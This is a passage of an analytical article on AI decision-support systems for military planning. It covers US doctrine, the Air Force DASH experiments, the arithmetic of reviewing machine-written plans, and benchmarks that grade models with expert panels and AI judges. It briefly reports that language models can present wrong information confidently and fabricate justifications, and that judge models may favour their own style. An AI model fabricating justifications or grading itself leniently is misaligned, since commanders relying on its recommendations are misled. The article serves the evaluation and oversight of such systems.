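# Making AI-generated military recommendations reliable and true to strategic goals, not merely fast

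## What AI systems recommend to commanders and what a good recommendation is

A military decision support system is software that analyses information and proposes options to a human who decides. It does not fire weapons. Armed forces have used such software for decades to forecast weather, pair weapons with targets and model whole campaigns. Developers have recently added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the systems can now draft a ranked target list or an outline plan far faster than a human staff. A recommendation is any output that reaches a commander or staff as a basis for action.

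Speed is easy to measure. It takes much longer to determine whether the available forces could carry out a recommendation, and whether doing so would achieve what the commander and the political leadership want. A staff that receives more options in the same hour also has less time to examine each one.

### From a mission to a decision

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the main US military planning manual, defines joint planning as working out how, when and where to use military capabilities to achieve objectives "within an acceptable level of risk". Planners call the objectives "ends", the capabilities "means", and the methods of using those capabilities "ways".

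In a fictional case, a naval task force has orders to keep a strait open to merchant shipping for 30 days. An enemy state holds the northern shore and attacks ships with missiles and mines. A neighbouring state holds the southern shore. It sympathises with the enemy but has stayed out of the war, and the orders require the task force to keep it out. The task force has four destroyers, two minehunters and a squadron of strike aircraft.

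The US Army's planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, and the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* is a reference guide to them for staff officers. Joint and naval staffs follow a similar sequence under other names, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* is the allied counterpart. The steps run as follows in the strait:

1. The headquarters receives the mission.
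2. The staff analyses it: what the order requires, what it forbids, which forces are fit to sail, what the enemy has on the northern shore.
3. The staff develops several courses of action. A course of action is one proposed way to carry out the mission, stating which forces do what, where and when. One might escort convoys, another might clear a mine-free lane and patrol it.
4. Officers war-game each course, playing it out move by move against a colleague who plays the enemy.
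5. The staff compares the courses, often in a table of scores known as a decision matrix.
6. The commander approves one, alters it or sends the staff back to work.
7. The staff writes and issues the orders.

Early in this sequence the commander states an intent, which briefly describes the operation's purpose and the desired end state. For the strait, it might be "Merchant ships pass every day until day 30. When we leave, the strait is open and the neighbour is still neutral." Subordinates follow the intent when the plan no longer fits. If a mine sinks one of the minehunters on day four, the captain of the other no longer has a valid plan, but still knows that shipping must move and that a detour through the neighbour's waters could do more harm than a day's delay.

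The commander also chooses the criteria for comparing courses of action. In Marine Corps University's planning lesson *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a fictional commander chooses six before the war game begins. Only one of them, tempo, is about speed. The others are risk, logistics, political or international considerations, friendly casualties, and how well each course addresses the enemy's centres of gravity (the main sources of its strength).

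### Where software enters

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI decision support products, most of them American, and sorts their proposed uses into three groups. Situational awareness covers mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting unusual ship movements and summarising news coverage. Planning and execution covers selecting targets and matching weapons to them, working out resupply, and generating courses of action or testing them for weaknesses. Prediction covers forecasting when a part will fail or whether a course of action will succeed.

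The evidence available for checking a system differs greatly from one heading to the next. A staff can compare a map of enemy ships with later photographs, or test a resupply plan against known distances and fuel stocks. A forecast that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of success is much harder to check, because the staff will carry out the plan once or not at all. Probasco and colleagues point out that forecasters can predict the weather reliably only about a week ahead, even with physical laws and dense measurements to work from, and neither is available for human decisions in war. They also cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still use such models to help them think.

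One product often spans all three headings. Palantir, a US software company, sells AIP, which merges separate streams of data and applies machine learning to help commanders follow events and identify targets. Scale AI, another US company, markets Donovan as a chatbot that customers can adapt to sensitive or classified data. Scale AI also leads Thunderforge, a project to bring language models and simulation into planning at major US headquarters. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced the project in March 2025. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates multiple courses of action for step three.

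The most widely used US system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data-fusion and targeting platform, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, with a settled place in the defence budget. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Palantir built Maven for intelligence and targeting. The analysis distinguishes Maven, which gives a shared picture of the enemy, from software that plans missions and directs thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time. Good results in finding targets would therefore be weak evidence that Maven could plan the defence of a strait.

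In such products, the language model takes a question typed in ordinary English, searches and summarises reports, and writes out options. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations that went further, in which a single assistant identified enemy units, looked up facts about the countries at war, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. They object to that breadth because operators will start using the assistant for untested tasks if nobody has specified which tasks the developer tested, and a conversational interface encourages them to do so.

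*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a targeting case. Analysts ask the system to find targets. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list that gives each target's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers one, with a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians.

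Humans make every decision in that story, but the software determines which sites are listed, in what order, and which strike options anyone considers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their case is an illustration, not a record of an operation, but it shows that an error would do its damage before the commander looks at the screen.

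The language model inside a system may also be replaced while the staff keep the same screens and product name. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention reports that Maven has incorporated Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 because the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

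### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has centred on autonomous weapons, and so has the best-known US policy, Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, but both kinds must undergo realistic testing, including tests against opponents who adapt.

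The directive does not cover stand-alone decision support software, because it expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets. The directive therefore covers software inside a missile battery that ranks incoming aircraft. Software at a headquarters that ranks a hundred buildings for tomorrow's strikes does similar work, with potentially wider consequences, but is not covered unless someone classes it as part of a weapon system.

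That may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December the Pentagon appears not to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is the one to work from. In June, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered systems that recommend targets as well as weapons.

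Outside experts disagree about the remedy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to include rules on human oversight of decision support, with a named person accountable for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target. CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon system to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

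The CSIS proposal is meant to extend the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but its definition still depends on the absence of a human. A system that ranks targets and then waits for an officer to click "approve" would not meet that definition, however little the officer checked. The proposal by Rosen and Anderson-Samways would cover such a system.

### Tests for a good recommendation

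US doctrine already has a method for rejecting bad plans, and it does not depend on whether a human or a machine wrote them. During step three of planning, the staff screens each course of action against five tests. Army manuals call one of these tests "suitable", while joint manuals call it "adequate".

| Test | Question for the staff | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do this with the time, space and resources it has? | Reliability |
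| Complete | Does the plan state who does what, where, when, how and why? | Reliability |
| Suitable or adequate | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's intent and guidance? | Goals |
| Acceptable | Is the advantage worth the cost and the risk? | Goals |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other courses to offer a real choice? | The set of options |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and the tests overlap. For example, a plan that would fail to stop the missiles is unsuitable as a matter of fact, whatever its purpose. The division is still useful because different people can answer the different questions. A logistics officer can settle most questions of feasibility by calculation, but only the commander, and sometimes only the political leadership, can decide what sacrifices are acceptable.

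Suppose that the staff in the strait asks its decision support system for a plan. Ninety seconds later, the system recommends three escorted convoys a day, each with two destroyers. The plan includes a timetable, radio procedures and a paragraph on reassuring the neighbour, and every line fits the commander's intent. But a destroyer needs a full day to make one transit, return and refuel, so three convoys a day require six destroyers. The task force has only four, so the plan is not viable. This sort of fault is easy to miss when a language model writes the plan, because fluent, detailed text looks complete at a glance. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that such models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

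A different recommendation is feasible and complete but defeats the purpose of the operation. The enemy's missile boats shelter between attacks in two harbours on the neighbour's coast, and the system proposes that the strike squadron destroy them there on the first night. The aircraft have the range, the munitions are aboard, the timings work, and attacks on shipping would probably fall sharply within days. But the strike would mean bombing the neighbour, which the task force has orders to keep out of the war.

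Comparing courses by score can hide this. Suppose the staff gives each course up to five points on each of four criteria, with more points for a better result. The harbour strike earns 5 for tempo, 5 for its effect on the enemy, 4 for avoiding friendly casualties and 1 for political considerations, a total of 15. A modest plan of two convoys a day, which four destroyers can sustain, earns 3, 2, 3 and 5, a total of 13, so the harbour strike wins. If the political criterion counts double, the convoys win by 18 to 16. When scores are added, a high score for tempo can offset a disastrous score elsewhere, and the choice of weights decides the strategy, whether or not anyone meant it to. A screening test doesn't allow high scores to make up for a failure. The harbour strike fails on suitability and should never reach the matrix, provided that whoever applies the test considers the whole intent.

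When software writes the options, their distinguishability deserves more attention than it usually gets. A system can produce ten convoy plans that differ only in departure times, which may seem to give the commander a wide choice but are all versions of the same idea.

Those five tests are for judging a plan, but judging the system that produced it requires other criteria. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, provides four by requiring all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement covers decision-support systems, although the directive does not.

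- **Reliability** is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Much hangs on "as required". If the contract for the strait system requires three courses of action within five minutes, three unworkable plans delivered on time would satisfy it.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The strait system may do well on exercise data and badly once the enemy jams its sensors or lays mines from fishing boats.
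- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A staff could probe it by adding the words "keep the neighbour out of the war" to the request and looking for the harbour strike to disappear.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. It matters from day two onward, when the staff can see what followed from the first day's advice.

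None of the four is the same as goal alignment, the match between what a recommendation would bring about and what the commander and the political leadership want. Steerability comes closest, but it takes the objectives as given. If an officer types only "keep the strait open for 30 days", a perfectly steerable system may well put the harbour strike at the top of its list. The error would be in the request, so testing the software alone would not find it.

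## Measuring speed and correctness separately

It is easier to time a system's answers and count how many would work than to test whether a commander's request left something out. The US Air Force did both in three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each experiment focused on one narrow task of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Software teams, mostly from private companies, built tools for the task, and the Air Force compared the results with what battle managers produced alone. Air Force officials use "valid" and "viable" more or less interchangeably for a recommendation that the forces could carry out and that makes tactical sense.

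| Experiment | Task | Speed | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are open against a unit or event | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for staff | Accuracy on par with humans; one tool about 70% valid |
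| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for staff | Best tool 97% valid, staff 48% |

### How the first two experiments worked

In DASH-1, four company teams and a team of Air Force coders wrote software to work out which actions toward a given unit, from bombing it to resupplying it, were possible, permitted and desirable. According to the Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), US and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. Changing the scenario kept them from reusing remembered answers, but they always used the tools second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

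Average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the experiment's team, described machine errors as "on par with human error". If the error rate was the same while the number of valid solutions tripled, the number of invalid solutions also tripled.

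DASH-2 focused on choosing a weapon for an already identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes six companies and an Air Force team testing their code in 45-minute simulations, often with battle managers sitting beside the developers. The software read each tasking order and returned a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force staff seldom handle. Several battle managers said this made them aware of options outside their own service, a benefit that measuring speed alone would miss.

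### Two accounts of DASH-2

Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the machines responded in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and were "on par with human performance" in accuracy. Days later, at an Air Force conference, Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a less favorable account. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans were "completely viable".

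The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, proposed for use in cloudy weather. The pairing looks complete on a list, and an officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to see why it would fail. In this example, the software left out a relevant fact. The headline refers to hallucinations, which usually means content that a language model invents, and a check for invented facts would not find this error.

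The two accounts are compatible. "On par" means that the two error rates were similar, not that either was low, and General Claude said that some of the plans would have failed. Both accounts would be true if three in ten plans were bad, whether humans or machines wrote them. At that rate, a staff that writes three plans produces about one bad one, and a machine that writes ten produces about three. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and at that rate about 90 of those would be bad.

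The official account also mentions a validity rate of 70 per cent, which a single change to an algorithm would have raised above 90. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that this was one vendor's result, so it is not an average for the experiment. The higher figure is an estimate, but it implies that one flaw caused at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations, since fixing it would have cut the bad share from 30 per cent to under 10. A reviewer who rejects plans one at a time would keep meeting the same fault, so somebody has to log the rejections, look for the pattern and tell the developer.

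The speed figures also need care. Ohlund said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120 according to General Claude's numbers, while Breaking Defense compared plans per minute and calculated a factor of 400. One airman told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about ten minutes, not 16. These multiples are hard to interpret without knowing when timing started and stopped, and whether they count plans or problems solved.

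### The 97 per cent and the 48 per cent

The Air Force published validity rates for both the human operators and the software in DASH-3. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain and the software all had to build complete courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, compared with around 19 minutes for the humans, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans.

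Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists Ohlund's own caveats about this comparison. The 97 per cent is the rate for the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 per cent is for the human participants as a group. Picking the best tool after seeing the results overstates its performance, especially if each tool faced only a few problems, and neither account gives a rate for the other tools. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew.

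The organisers also tried to unsettle the humans by hurrying them throughout and giving them problems outside their normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled warship adrift. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, with tables of missiles, jammers and their chances of success, but the humans forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of how often a trained joint staff would go wrong on familiar work.

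The winning company had prepared its data unusually thoroughly, standardising every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could process. In a real headquarters, reports arrive in inconsistent formats all day, and somebody would have to do this work during the fight. The one-minute figure does not include that preparation time.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. In General Claude's example from DASH-2, cloud made the plan a bad one, so the DASH-3 score cannot show that developers have fixed that kind of fault.

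Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations. That is encouraging, but the tools worked from a fixed set of data that humans had already verified, which is a well-known way to prevent hallucinations. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or a plan may count as valid and still need work before anyone could issue it as an order.

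Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about 67 per cent of the finished plans would be free of error (0.97 to the power of 13). The true figure could be higher, because later steps might catch earlier mistakes. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

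DASH-3 supports the narrower but still valuable claim that software with clean reference data can use all of it under time pressure that makes people forget some of it.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran MASH, an experiment that linked the tasks from all three DASH events into one workflow. A captain quoted by Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends showed much faster decisions and that data analysis was still under way. Neither account gives a validity rate, although errors would accumulate in a chain of tools. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, mentions data on operators' workload from the next event but gives no validity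 rate either.

### Checking sets the pace

Commanders should act only on plans that have survived a check, so the quality that matters is the quality after checking. It depends on three numbers. Let v be the share of a system's plans that are good, s the share of good plans that the reviewer passes, and d the catch rate, which is the share of bad plans that the reviewer stops. Out of everything the system produces, a fraction vs is good and passes, and a fraction (1 − v)(1 − d) is bad and passes anyway. The probability that an approved plan is good is therefore:

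P(good | passed) = vs / (vs + (1 − v)(1 − d))

Suppose a reviewer passes 95 per cent of good plans and catches 60 per cent of bad ones. These rates are assumptions, and a tired reviewer may do worse. The table applies these rates to 300 plans, the number each of the two fastest DASH-2 tools produced per problem.

| Share of plans that are good (v) | Bad plans among 300 | Bad plans the reviewer passes | Share of passed plans that are good |
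|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (humans in DASH-3) | 156 | 62 | 69% |
| 0.70 (one tool in DASH-2) | 90 | 36 | 85% |
| 0.90 (the same tool after the fix) | 30 | 12 | 96% |
| 0.97 (best tool in DASH-3) | 9 | 4 | 99% |

The same reviewer doing the same work approves 36 bad plans in one case and four in another. With the 70 per cent tool, the reviewer would have to catch about 98 per cent of the bad plans for better checking alone to make 99 per cent of approved plans good. The formula also shows that a review is worthless if it rejects good and bad plans at the same rate, say 5 per cent of each, because the proportion of good plans stays unchanged.

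Reviewing 300 plans takes 10 hours at two minutes each and 25 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing all 6,000 plans from the DASH-2 hour would take 200 hours at two minutes each.

A sensible staff would read the plans from the top of the ranking and stop once it had enough. Say the commander wants three approved plans, each check takes five minutes, and v is 0.70. Each plan then has a 78.5 per cent chance of passing, so the reviewer must read 3.8 plans on average, which takes 19 minutes. The machine's writing time is negligible. A human staff working at the DASH-2 pace would need about 20 minutes to write 3.8 plans and, if they were no better than the machine's, the same 19 minutes to check them. The whole process therefore takes 39 minutes with human planners and 19 with the machine, so software that writes plans 400 times faster only doubles the overall speed.

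Doubling it still helps considerably. But the writing already takes only seconds, so further gains would have to come from quicker checks or a higher v. The calculation also assumes that each plan passes or fails independently of the others. If the top ten plans all fail to account for the cloud, reading further down the list will not help.

### When a check is worth its delay

A check prevents a loss only when the plan is bad and the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability (1 − v)d. Call the loss from acting on a bad plan L, the cost of each minute of delay c, and the length of the check in minutes t. The check is worth its delay when:

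(1 − v)dL > ct

L and c must be in the same unit, which could be ships, lives or points on a scale that the commander accepts.

In the strait example, a system with v at 0.70 proposes tomorrow's convoy schedule, and the reviewer's catch rate is 0.6. A bad schedule could leave a destroyer short of fuel beside merchant ships within missile range, which the commander rates as a loss of 100 points. Checking the schedule saves 0.3 × 0.6 × 100, or 18 points on average. The convoy does not sail for eight hours, so each minute of delay loses only 0.1 points, and a 30-minute check loses 3. The staff should therefore check the schedule, and the check would be worth doing as long as it took less than three hours.

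Now suppose a missile is 90 seconds from one of the destroyers and the same system recommends an interceptor. A bad choice again loses 100 points, but each minute of delay loses 40, because the ship has fewer chances to fire. A 30-second check would lose 20 points and save 18, so the crew should fire without it, even though three recommendations in ten are bad. The checking therefore has to happen in peacetime tests, when delay doesn't put ships at risk. This result doesn't justify putting such a system on a ship.

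In practice, c is rarely constant. It is often zero for a while because the ships are still refuelling or the aircraft are waiting for darkness, and a useful check done in that time loses nothing. The rule also leaves out good plans that a reviewer wrongly rejects. A stricter version adds v(1 − s)R to the right-hand side, where R is the loss from replacing a good plan. In the convoy case, with R at 10 points, that adds only 0.35.

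A wrong value for v does more damage. If the staff in the strait used the 97 per cent from DASH-3, the expected benefit of checking the convoy schedule would fall from 18 points to 1.8. That is less than the 3 points lost to the delay, so under the rule they would skip the check. They could then skip it on a cloudy night, when it is most needed, because of a score from a test without real weather.

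Sometimes nobody can put a defensible number on L, as when an error could draw a neutral neighbour into a war. The staff can instead calculate how large L must be for the check to be worthwhile. With v at 0.97, d at 0.6 and 3 points of harm from delay, L must exceed 167 points, or about 1.7 times the harm of the failed convoy. A commander can judge whether the loss would be that large without naming an exact figure, and for a strike on the neighbour's harbours it plainly would be.

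### The argument over speed

People who want faster systems can accept this arithmetic and reply that c is larger than cautious planners suppose. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* sets out the argument, in its account of DASH-1, that an enemy who observes, decides and acts sooner can get a full cycle ahead of a slower opponent. By the time the slower staff finishes checking an excellent plan, the situation it addressed has passed. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, adds that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks now move faster than people can follow unaided.

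*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports on a tool that Air Force Special Operations Command used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, said that necessity had driven the service to apply the machine learning tools it had to hand. This is a commander's judgement and not a controlled comparison, but it describes a real drawback of waiting, since the aircraft in that campaign would have flown without the tool if the service had held it back for a long evaluation.

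The Pentagon turned this reasoning into policy in its AI strategy of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", the strategy directs senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It requires monthly reports on how quickly seven lead projects deploy their systems and complete their operational cycles, and it calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of release. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off. It also mentions a Navy program said to have cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

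The strategy does not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means a match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. It also does not estimate either of the risks it compares, or distinguish how soon a force fields a system from how quickly a staff acts on the system's output. A navy could install a planning tool this month and still spend 30 minutes checking every convoy schedule. As a general rule for decisions, the claim holds for the interceptor but not for the convoy.

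The case for speed is easier to defend when it is about fielding, because a force that gives operators tools early can learn from the failures, provided somebody records which recommendations were wrong. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's object identifications in Epic Fury were correct. The latest public figures they found date from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures measure object recognition, which is a different task from planning. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but if the military cannot tell whether it has, it is not learning much from fielding the software early.

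Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old bureaucratic barriers long overdue, but they object that the capacity to evaluate systems has not grown to match. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that, according to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Meanwhile, intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. To check each decision for two minutes, the military would need about 33 people reviewing at once without a break. Kane and Chaudhry expect the review to become a formality if there are fewer.

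They also argue that skipping evaluation slows adoption, because operators avoid tools whose failures nobody has studied. Consistent with this, The War Zone describes a fighter pilot in a Pentagon research trial who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. But The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, so distrust has not stopped people from using AI for everyday work. It might still stop them in a targeting cell, but one pilot's case is not enough evidence to tell.

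Other critics accept the need for urgency but question where it applies. *Off Target* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) working paper on alignment problems in national security, accepts that recent US policy is right to hurry. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), identifies drafting contracts and predicting maintenance faults as work that AI could speed up, but defends human oversight as a guard against catastrophic risks. In the rule's terms, L is small for a clumsy draft contract but very large for a mistaken strike.

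Much of the disagreement is about whether a brief lead in military AI could decide a conflict. One side in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* holds that it might, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. If so, c is very large and many checks would fail the test. The other side answers that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves. Neither DASH nor the Iran war can settle this, because DASH compared tools with staffs in a simulation and Iran was not a rival with comparable AI.

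Both sides still need to know what the speed achieves, and the new measures will not show this. The Pentagon strategy calls for measures of "mission impact" but not for an error rate. Inkstick, an online magazine, objects that the strategy judges success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability, which is a little unfair given the "mission impact" measures. The Navy's main measure, Mean Time to Effect, is the time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response, and a wrong response would count the same as a right one. Annett, who favours speed, also asks for measures of decision quality.

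A more useful measure of speed would include the time a recommendation takes to pass its check. The force would publish this time alongside the share of passed recommendations that later proved faulty. For the three plans in the strait, the figures would be 19 minutes and 15 per cent, whereas the vendor's brochure might have listed eight seconds.

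## Testing whether recommended plans would work

The value of checking a plan depends on v, the share of a system's plans that are good, and a force can learn v only by testing the system. Testers have to decide what they are claiming, choose the problems, choose who or what grades the answers, repeat the trials enough times, and report failures in a form commanders can use.

### The claim and the problems

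A test needs a claim that could prove false, and "the system supports maritime planning" is so vague that it hardly could. A better claim for the strait would be: "With current reports on fuel, weather and ship readiness, the system's top-ranked convoy schedule for the next 24 hours is viable at least 95 times in 100." This specifies the task, the inputs, the output to be judged and the pass mark. Only the top-ranked schedule counts, because a hurried officer may read no further.

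The claim also limits where the result applies. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. In the strait, an allied destroyer with different fuel needs might be enough to cause it.

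Testers should also use the exact version of the software that the force will install, because compressing a model can make its decisions worse. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts, and ran three small models in compressed form on a laptop, as a unit in the field might. Storing each of the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut Phi-3 Mini's decision score from 0.22 to 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1. The small models performed poorly even before compression, so this result is weak evidence about larger ones.

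Test problems should resemble real planning work, including its mess. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the newest planning benchmark, uses ten fictional crises written by planning experts. Each comes with a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The packets include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The model must write the mission analysis, the second step of the planning sequence. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to armed forces and so has an interest in the results, but they have published the packets, the answers and the grades.

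No model can have read about an invented crisis, but a model tested on a real battle may remember what happened instead of working out a plan. Li and colleagues removed the names of countries, places and weapons from their scenarios, then gave models the opening lines and discarded any scenario that a model continued from memory. A stricter statistical screen requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could apply it only to open models. The three closed models, which received only the weaker screening, scored highest.

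An average score depends on the mix of scenarios. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. A tester could therefore raise either model's average by adding more desert scenarios. For the strait, the scenarios should match the conditions the task force expects, and rare, dangerous scenarios, such as a night with two ships disabled, should be scored separately.

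### Grading by experts and by AI judges

Experienced planners can judge a plan as a whole and notice faults missing from a checklist, but they also disagree with each other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified planners grade the same 190 points, and the panel split two against two on 26 of them. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One officer's verdict is therefore a noisy measurement. Several officers should grade each plan separately, without knowing whether a human or a machine wrote it.

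Grading errors also make the gap between a better tool and a worse one look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader passes 95 per cent of good plans and catches 60 per cent of bad ones, the rates assumed earlier for a reviewer. A tool with 97 per cent good plans would score 93 per cent, and one with 48 per cent good plans would score 66 per cent. The worse tool's score is too high because the grader misses many of its bad plans.

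Because expert time is scarce, recent benchmarks have experts write checklists and a language model do the marking. The checklists for the ten crises contain 1,257 pass-or-fail items. On the 164 expert-graded points where the planners had a majority, the AI judge agreed with that majority 78 per cent of the time. Adding the judge to the panel as a fifth member barely changed the panel's level of agreement (kappa), so the judge is useful but only about as reliable as one more planner.

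The judge was least reliable on the most serious errors. Across 22 verdicts on critically harmful moves, a majority of the planners found the error in 9 per cent of cases, while the judge found it in 45 per cent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the gap to confusing wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the error was present, and they corrected 13 items before the main test. Even so, the counts of serious errors are less trustworthy than the overall scores.

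Li and colleagues used three AI judges, all from among the nine models under test, and one of them was the top scorer. A model might favour its own style of answer, although in *MA-Bench* no judge favoured models from its own developer by more than 0.03 points on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Using judges that are not under test would remove this doubt with little extra effort.

Neither planners nor AI judges see what would happen if the force carried out the plan. If they all assume that the enemy has no mines left, they will approve a plan that depends on that assumption.

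### Scoring in a simulator

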